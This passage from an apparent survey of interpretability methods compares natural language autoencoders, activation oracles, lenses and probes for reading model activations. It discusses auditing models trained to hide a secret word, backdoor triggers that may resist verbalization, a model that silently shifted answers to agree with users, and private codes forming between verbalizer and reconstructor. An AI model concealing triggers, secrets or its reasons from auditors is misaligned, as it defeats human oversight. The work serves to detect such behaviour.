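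Since the edit changed only the words about reward, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The steering also tests only the edited part of a description, so it doesn't support the description's other claims.

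### Changes to the recipe

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested several changes to the NLA on Qwen3-8B. Their baseline NLA reads one activation from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. On six of the Taboo models, however, it found the secret word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. Their new version therefore reads 28 layers at once, from 8 to 35. It still reconstructs only layer 24, because reconstructing more layers brought no clear benefit. The new version did better than the baseline on those six models, and about as well or better on the other tests.

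They then added information from earlier in the text, as one extra input vector:

z = Σ wₛ W_V hₛ

Here hₛ is the layer-24 activation at an earlier position s, W_V is a learned matrix, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to exp(τ cos(hₜ, W_K hₛ)), where hₜ is the current activation, W_K is another learned matrix and τ is a learned number. Positions where W_K hₛ is closest in direction to hₜ therefore get the largest weights. This pooled input helped the NLA identify the period when a book was written but otherwise made little difference.

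Feeding in the activations from 12 neighbouring positions directly gave a similar improvement, but the descriptions then copied more of the text. The longest copied run grew from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a separate reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from repeating the last few words, from which a reader would learn nothing new.

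Bazzani and Mossing added a factuality reward to reduce false claims. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the original text and four continuations the model might write, then gives it a score s from 1 to 9. Training adds β(s − 5)/4 to the usual reward, with β set so that factuality accounts for about half the variation. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description of a notice about a Korean language programme became an "academic event or presentation announcement". They therefore applied the reward only in 50 extra steps after the main 500. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected by steering.

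*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses the same problem with a two-stage verbalizer and preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better outputs over worse ones. A verbalizer of this kind built on the small model Qwen3-4B read larger models better than verbalizers made from those models did.

Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version that can read the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, because describing every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Averaging works better when the information is spread across many tokens. A Taboo model's secret word shows up mainly at the start of its reply, so averaging dilutes it. When a model invents a fact, signs of the invention appear throughout the invented passage, so averaging over it makes them easier to find.

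### Longer training

The combination of many layers, pooled positions and the factuality reward beat the baseline on most of Bazzani and Mossing's tests. Longer training did not improve every score either. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, but it got worse at naming the technique behind a maths answer and at dating books, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Its scores for guessing a blogger's age and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat.

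Bazzani and Mossing suggest different reasons for these patterns. The activations may contain little information about the blogger's age or about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case no training could extract it. The maths technique and the book's period do appear in earlier descriptions, so the activations must give some clue to them. But a description has limited space, and mentioning them may help reconstruction less than mentioning something else. Other scores kept rising, which suggests that the existing reward works for some information and the NLA only needs more training.

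Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they trained their verbalizers on the LatentQA questions to turn them into activation oracles. Every oracle that started from an NLA did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6. However, a verbalizer trained with only the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one that also had reinforcement learning. Models first trained to reproduce the text before an activation were often about as good, and this training was simpler and cheaper.

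## What does the residual stream hold about the input and the coming output?

An activation can contain information about the text so far, retrieved facts, inferences about the user, and preparation for upcoming words. These contents vary by layer and token position.

### From tokens to predictions

Before the first layer, the vector at each position identifies a single token, which is often ambiguous. "Jordan" could be a country, a river or one of many people. The early layers have to determine which word or name the token belongs to. The *Patchscopes* readings of "Alexander the Great" show this process, starting with Great Britain and reaching Alexander only after several layers.

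In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early attention layers add to the "Jordan" position the information that the previous token was "Michael". The MLP layers that follow use the pair like a key in a lookup table and add facts about Michael Jordan to the residual stream, including basketball and Chicago. The word "sport" comes later in the prompt, so the "Jordan" position has no information about which fact will be needed. At "of", attention copies "basketball" from the earlier position, and the model outputs it.

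The lookup has to respond to the combination of names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone called Michael Duncan did. A model that just added a contribution from "Michael" to one from "Duncan" would tend to make this mistake. Researchers developed this account by studying Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, using 1,500 athletes from three sports. They think the lookup mostly happens in the first fifth of the layers.

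*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a middle stage in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about layer 38 to layer 92 on its scale of 0 to 100. In these layers, the top word on the J-lens list tends to stay the same from one token to the next, as a topic or a step in an argument would. Below layer 38, the top word has little to do with those at neighbouring tokens. Above layer 92, the list switches to the next token, and the lens predicts the model's output much better.

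The lower boundary could be an artefact, because the J-lens reads early layers poorly. The researchers therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of two countries' starting vectors:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries. As α rose from 0 to 1, the researchers measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for country B towards its value for country A. In the early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for country B and then switched abruptly to its value for country A. The researchers tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and the pattern suggests that the model settles on an interpretation at around that depth. Earlier layers can still contain facts, since the lookup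 in Pythia happens earlier and "Japan" appeared in the R-lens output at layer 2 of an open model.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found three stages in open models by measuring how each layer transforms a small change in its input. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 0 to 4 rotate and distort the change strongly, layers 5 to 19 distort it much less, and the remaining layers rotate it less and less. These stages describe how the layers transform a change, not what the vectors represent, and their boundaries differ from those in Claude. When they followed small changes through all the layers, only about seven of the 4,096 initial directions still had much effect on the final vector.

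### How much of the text survives

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. This suggests that the model doesn't lose most of its input across its layers, despite the previous result. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. For standard transformers, this function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights have no chance of falling in it. It can't be zero for all weights, because for any two different prompts, one can construct weights that give them different activations. Training starts from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that ordinary training steps don't move the weights into that set.

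They also looked for counterexamples. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token activation in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched.

Two activations can differ and still be hard to tell apart. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair were only 0.001 apart. To recover text, Nikolaou and colleagues use the activations at every position in a layer, not only the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works as follows:

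1. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it.
2. With the first token known, only one choice of second token reproduces the second activation.
3. SIPIT continues in this way to the end of the prompt, using gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

On GPT-2 small, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, averaging 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last activation.

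*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a variant that searches among continuous vectors and commits to a real token only at the end of each search. On GPT-2, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. Most of the errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. SIPIT was much faster and made no errors on the prompts used to compare the two, but the variant can detect its own mistakes, because a wrong token fails to reproduce the activation.

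Other work narrows the claim. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is not strictly invertible, since several of its operations can turn different vectors into the same one. The claim holds because the inputs are restricted to sequences of real tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no matching activations at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The hardest prompts to distinguish also became harder as they got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations.

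The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so one such activation can't distinguish all possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text can be recovered from the last activation alone. They trained an adapter to convert the activation into inputs for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, this method recovered roughly half of the words. With Llama 3.1 8B as both models, the word-overlap score (from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones.

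The recovered text preserved the topic better than the wording. For example, a passage about the 18 films submitted for a prize at the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about 14 films at the 80th. Some of this similarity might come from guessing how Wikipedia articles usually go. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on activations paired with unrelated passages, the results were far worse, so the reconstruction does depend on the activation. Sentence structure was easiest to recover around layer 10 of Llama's 32, and the names of people and things around layer 15. A verbalizer could answer questions from such recovered text without reading anything else in the activation, a possibility the next section examines.

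### What the model adds to the text

Activations also contain information that the text doesn't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. The predictive concept decoder gave similar answers about whether the model took its user for a man. But the evidence on user traits is thin, and not every trait is easy to read. Training did not make Bazzani and Mossing's NLA better at guessing a blogger's age.

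The evidence is clearer for information that comes from the model's own training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies models trained to withhold a secret word, which appears in only 3 of 384 transcripts. NLA descriptions could include the word while the model was still reading the question, before it had written any hint. These were unlikely to be lucky guesses, because at most 1.9% of the descriptions included another model's secret word.

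A chat model also starts computing its response early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After that training, words for empathy or safety concerns appear in the J-lens readout while the model is still processing the user's message.

The task affects which of this content a lens can find. In another experiment from that paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information both times, so the absence of a property's name from the readout is weak evidence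 that the model isn't tracking that property.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic researchers found evidence that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line, even though it writes one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. They used the carrot couplet from the previous section, in which the model usually rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit".

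The NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit, but it also contains a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and several lines of verse that are not in the prompt. The description's repeated theme is therefore more trustworthy than its details.

The researchers tested the theme by steering with an edited description about a mouse. One second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of α = 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common, though together they ended fewer than 80% of the lines. Some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers put the overall success rate at about half.

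They suggest the failures may have occurred because the plan has more influence at a layer other than the one the NLA reads, because it involves several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inexact. On Haiku 3.5, the NLA was trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, and the results were more reliable, which supports the first explanation.

Steering might have worked by making "mouse" more likely at the end of the line, without affecting any plan. A change in the words before the rhyme is therefore better evidence of planning. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appears in the J-lens readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the "fight" component for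 "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The model produced "morning" before it reached the rhyme, presumably because "morning" goes well with "light". This is only one couplet, but it shows a planned word influencing the words before it.

### Answering in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". The word therefore does not seem to have triggered the switch. The model had apparently represented the user as a likely Russian speaker writing in a second language.

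They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Mentions of the language the model eventually used began well before the switch and continued throughout. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not naming foreign languages at random. The counts don't show that the model attributed the language to the user. That interpretation comes from reading the descriptions.

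The researchers suspected a fault in the training data because the model seemed to favor the user's "real" language so strongly. If someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, the model would learn to respond to subtle signs of a foreign speaker by answering in that person's language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

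The discovery supports the hypothesis well, because the researchers had described the faulty examples before they found them. To prove that those examples caused the switching, they would need to compare the model with one trained without them. The case also shows the value of a method that doesn't need a question in advance, because few people would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

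### Content at other positions

Reading one activation can miss information that the model has stored at another token and will retrieve later. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later retrieved that answer instead of using the tool's.

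The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much SAE features at different positions contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original question, contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. An activation just before the answer may contain neither number if it comes from a layer below the attention step that fetches them. An activation from above that step may contain 491 but not show where the number came from.

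All four families of methods have this limitation when they read one position at a time. Some of the probes and verbalizers in earlier sections read more than one position, which helps, but their readings still don't show which earlier position the model used. To find that out, researchers have to trace the attention between positions or patch the activations at them.

### Computation stored in the weights

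Before the model reads "Jordan", the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball is stored only in its weights, so no method can find it in an activation. After the model looks up this fact, the activation contains "basketball" but not the rule that distinguishes Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan. Vocabulary lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers all read the results of a computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore list a model's algorithms among the things an NLA can't reveal.

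Activations on ordinary prompts may not reveal behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. If a model has been trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger phrase, for example, its activations on other prompts may contain no trace of the link between the phrase and the behaviour. Transcoders and attribution graphs come closer to showing the computation, but only for the prompts that researchers give them. Studying the weights directly is also difficult. Researchers studying how Pythia recalls facts about athletes showed that the early MLP layers performed the lookup, but they couldn't break it down into steps they understood.

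### Circles and curves

Most reading methods look for concepts along separate directions, but some concepts have a shape that no single direction can capture. In 2024 Engels and colleagues showed that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. In an idealized version, with Monday as day 0, day k has two coordinates:

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear probe along the first coordinate gives Monday a score of 1, but it can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday (both 0.62), Wednesday from Saturday (both −0.22), or Thursday from Friday (both −0.90). Seven probes, one pointing at each day, would identify the day correctly, but someone would have to compare the probes' directions to see that the days lie on a circle.

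The circle also makes steering harder. Moving two days later is a rotation, and no single added vector can perform it for every day. The vector that takes Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any day. The nearest day to that point is Thursday, but the right answer is Sunday.

To break lines at a regular width, a model has to track how many characters it has written since the last break. In 2025, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a curve into separate features, each active over a range of counts. Any one feature then looks like a detector for lines of a certain length, and its label doesn't indicate that it belongs to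 a continuous curve.

The J-lens can miss a model's count of line length. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping the J-lens components that represent counts in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers instead asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The same swap changed that answer to "65". The results were similar across 11 passages, so the model appears to track line length in a form that doesn't show up in the J-lens readout and to convert it into number words only when a task requires them.

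An NLA might do better, because its verbalizer is a full language model and can in principle read information that isn't stored linearly. But it could only put the count into words, not show the curve. Each activation is a single point on the curve, so researchers have to find the shape by comparing activations from many lines of text of different lengths.

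## Do verbal descriptions report the activation or guess at the text behind it?

Suppose a verbalizer reads activations from a prompt about France and correctly names the euro. It may have read the currency from the activations, or it may have read only that the prompt mentions France and supplied the euro from its own knowledge. In the second case, an auditor could have learned just as much from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide privileged information, their term for what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

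### Answering from rebuilt text

The first experiment used simple factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA data and given the prompt's activations answered 64% of them correctly on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given the prompt as text instead. On Ministral 8B, the model given text did better, with 68% against the verbalizer's 61%. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

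In the second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a reader to rebuild it and answer questions from the rebuilt version. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama that never received the activations.

| Question | Reader with activations | Rebuilt text only | Original text only |
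|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 59% | 58% |
| A product's company | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 42% | 43% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |

The rebuilt text did at least as well as the activations on four of the six tasks, but worse on the two about athletes. Errors in rebuilding can't explain the shortfall, since the original text did no better. The activations may have given the reader extra information, because models can retrieve an athlete's sport as soon as they have processed the name. But the scoring also favoured the reader, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and the ordinary Llama tended to give longer answers.

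With a single activation, the rebuilt text was less accurate. It still matched or beat *Patchscopes* on currencies, foods and companies, but did much worse on athletes and constellations. *Patchscopes* had an advantage because the researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the reading model and counted a success if any of the outputs was right. With one attempt from layer 15, *Patchscopes* scored 16% or less on every task, and the rebuilt text beat it on five of the six.

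These experiments show that a reader could answer from the text, but not that any particular reader does. To separate the reader's knowledge from that of the model it reads, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on biographies of invented people. The reader had never seen these biographies. When the people's attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, the reader gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the reader's answers matched the original, stereotyped biographies better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. When the names and attributes were both made up, the reader got nothing right.

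In the reverse test, the reader had learned the invented facts and the other model had not. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one gave the invented answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of this.

Later models that read activations do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, which had broader training, must have obtained some facts about invented people from the activations, but missed most.

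### Text inversion in activation oracles

More than half of an activation oracle's training examples ask for the text just before or after an activation. The oracle may therefore answer other questions by recovering nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (ICML 2026) calls this text inversion. A longer account of the experiments, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes several attempts to rule it out on Qwen3 32B.

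In one experiment, the model solved problems that came in a complete and an incomplete version. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. An oracle given the activations at these phrases reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and its answer was the same in 53 of the 54 pairs. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words in the phrases, although the activations there may contain little about the missing information.

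In another test, the model had changed some of its answers to agree with a user, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Given the whole response, the oracle distinguished these from unaffected answers with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. The oracle also failed on arithmetic, where it kept giving the same few numbers for different problems.

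The researchers then looked at cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to reconsider its reasoning. They edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the words at the reading position the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before the reading position.

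Information stored in the oracle itself can also mislead an auditor. Qwen models contain information about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown but often refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen revealed such facts at least as readily without activations as with them. The researchers therefore recommend running an oracle without activations as a standard check, along with using test questions that can't be answered from nearby text.

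Some successes pass such controls. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards a pirate persona, a language model reading its output detected no change, but the oracle mentioned the sea and a mood of adventure. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test of three models with different secret words. The user's message and the surrounding chat format were identical, so rebuilding the input can't explain why the NLA's descriptions named a different word for each model.

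However, steering and fine-tuning may be unusually easy to detect. The account of the oracle experiments suggests that fine-tuning a model to have a secret or a quirk can shift its activations much as a steering vector does. A passing thought on an ordinary prompt may have a weaker effect on them.

### False claims in NLA descriptions

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question, so there is no question to suggest a plausible guess. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give NLA descriptions more weight than an oracle's answers. When they turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question could change scores by 10 percentage points.

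The descriptions still contain many false claims. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly says that the passage gives someone's full name, but the names it includes, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", are wrong.

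Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. In the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. Not all of these claims are false, because a correct claim about something the model had recalled or expected would also count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

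Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a claim is reliable. They applied the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the claims in its descriptions. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. On a passage about a Korean dynasty, for instance, a description might get the dynasty right but name a king the passage never mentions. Most false claims had some connection to the text.

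The researchers also read the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared in earlier ones. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for the oracles' free-text answers about secret words. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model reading the activations makes every time.

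The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All of these tests used claims about the input, which a judge can check. Claims about what the model is thinking may have a different error rate.

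Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it might be expected to fall if false claims help reconstruction less than true ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two problems correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96.

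### Tests for hidden codes

A claim that is false to a human reader could still carry information if the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. The tests on Claude showed little sign of one, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected reconstruction. Two other rewrites made reconstruction considerably worse, but they also took out content, by removing contradictory claims or cutting the description to a few sentences.

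*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction and paraphrases scored 0.75. Hiding function words such as "the" and "of" lowered the score to 0.72, while hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mainly on what the text means.

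Private codes did appear when Dingeto trained NLAs on small artificial models that had learned only simple, template-based stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description placed her "at the market carrying a mirror" and still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another wrong word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using these false words as signals.

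Codes of this kind developed in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the false words but still relied on the true ones, so the code was private to the original pair. These results show that the training objective allows private codes. They come from eight-layer models with tiny vocabularies, so they don't show that the released NLAs use such codes.

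### How a false description can reconstruct well

In another test on the Qwen NLA, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, a description can keep a high score with many of its details wrong. Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general topic, which suggests that the activations did not contain many of the details.

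In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that a problem would remain even if every detail about the text were correct. A description can earn its reward by identifying the activation, whether or not it correctly says what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second explains it as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to find the right region of activation space, even if the second is replaced with the false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class.

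The reconstruction reward depends only on how close the reconstruction ĥ comes to the activation h. If two versions of a description lead to the same ĥ, they earn the same reward. In practice, changing a claim in the description would probably move ĥ a little, but the reward would depend on whether ĥ moved closer to h, not on whether the claim was true.

In the deletion experiment, true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones, but Šekrst and Geld argue that similarity to the text could explain the whole pattern. True claims are the most similar to the text on average, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. The experiment also didn't test any claims about what the model was doing.

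To check such a claim, Šekrst and Geld would change the state and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this when they edited "reward" to "penalty" and steered Claude towards odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the model's choice, but they think it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward. They suggest that an NLA's output list claims about an activation's role separately from claims about its content, and mark untested claims as hypotheses.

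### Two proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. They point out that when activations have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. A description can therefore be informative and earn nothing for it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the remaining two still average to zero. The expected error is 2 with or without the description.

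In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally plausible originals. The description "horizontal" identifies the original as (1, 0), so it earns a reward.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
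| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions also had fewer writing errors and were about as useful for answering questions about the text. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the gains.

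Dingeto changed the model that the NLA reads. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the model's training and uses the combined loss

L = L_language + w × L_classifiers

The classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and w sets their importance. This training pushes the model to store those facts where a linear probe can find them. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

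Dingeto trained Pythia 160M, a small open model, to keep a record of which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. When a new NLA named words as part of the context, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Separate probes were more reliable, ranking the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probes still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.508 without RECAP.

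The protection covers only the chosen words, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Adding RECAP to a finished model requires more training. RECAP also doesn't show that the model uses the stored facts, and nobody has tested it on a large model.

### When a description is better than the text

Bazzani and Mossing found cases where descriptions helped a model more than the input itself did, which could not happen if the descriptions only repeated the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period when a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English, after removing documents that gave the answer away. Qwen received either the text or several NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in that text. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen was more accurate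 with the descriptions for almost every wording.

This is the best evidence that descriptions can provide more than a rebuilt text. A model can predict the next word of an old book more easily if it has picked up the book's period, even if it can't name the period when asked. But the verbalizer may have added some inferences of its own. Before its main training, it was trained to imitate analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and it may have learned to mention such attributes from them.

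Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input. An auditor who wants to know when a book was written would do better to give the text to a stronger model. The descriptions are more useful for finding out what Qwen itself has picked up, or for auditing a model when no stronger one is available.

In another of Dingeto's comparisons, the Qwen 2.5 reconstructor scored 0.84 when it read a description but only 0.27 when it read the original text. This seems to favour the descriptions, but the reconstructor was trained on descriptions and so was poorly prepared for ordinary text. The reconstructor that Bazzani and Mossing trained on ordinary text recovered most of the variance from the last 12 tokens alone. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the unfamiliar format explains much of the gap between Dingeto's scores.

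### Information that may resist description

An activation may also contain information that a verbalizer can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when methods that analyse its internals can detect it, and the verbalizer may share this limitation because it starts as a copy of that model. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far, though an audit that relies on the descriptions might not reveal such omissions.

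The evidence is clearer that probes identify information more accurately than verbalizers report it. In one set of Dingeto's artificial stories, a probe could identify certain facts 55–72% of the time, but descriptions stated them correctly 15–26% of the time. On Pythia with RECAP, when a probe and the verbalizer found the same share of the words in the context, about 80% of the words the probe identified were actually there, compared with 44–63% for the verbalizer. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true claims did not close this gap.

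A reader can also have blind spots for particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes these in fine-tuned oracles, and distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to express it. The model may still represent a concept that the description doesn't mention. An auditor who suspects a specific concept and has labelled examples can check for it separately with a probe. A backdoor's trigger is harder to check for, because the auditor usually doesn't know what to label.

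## Can these methods follow reasoning that the model never writes down?

A model can name the capital of the country that makes champagne without writing "France". To follow this step, a researcher has to find "France" in the activations and then show that the model used it to reach "Paris". The best evidence that this is possible comes from the Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction based on average effects on the model's later output.

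### Swapping a step in the middle

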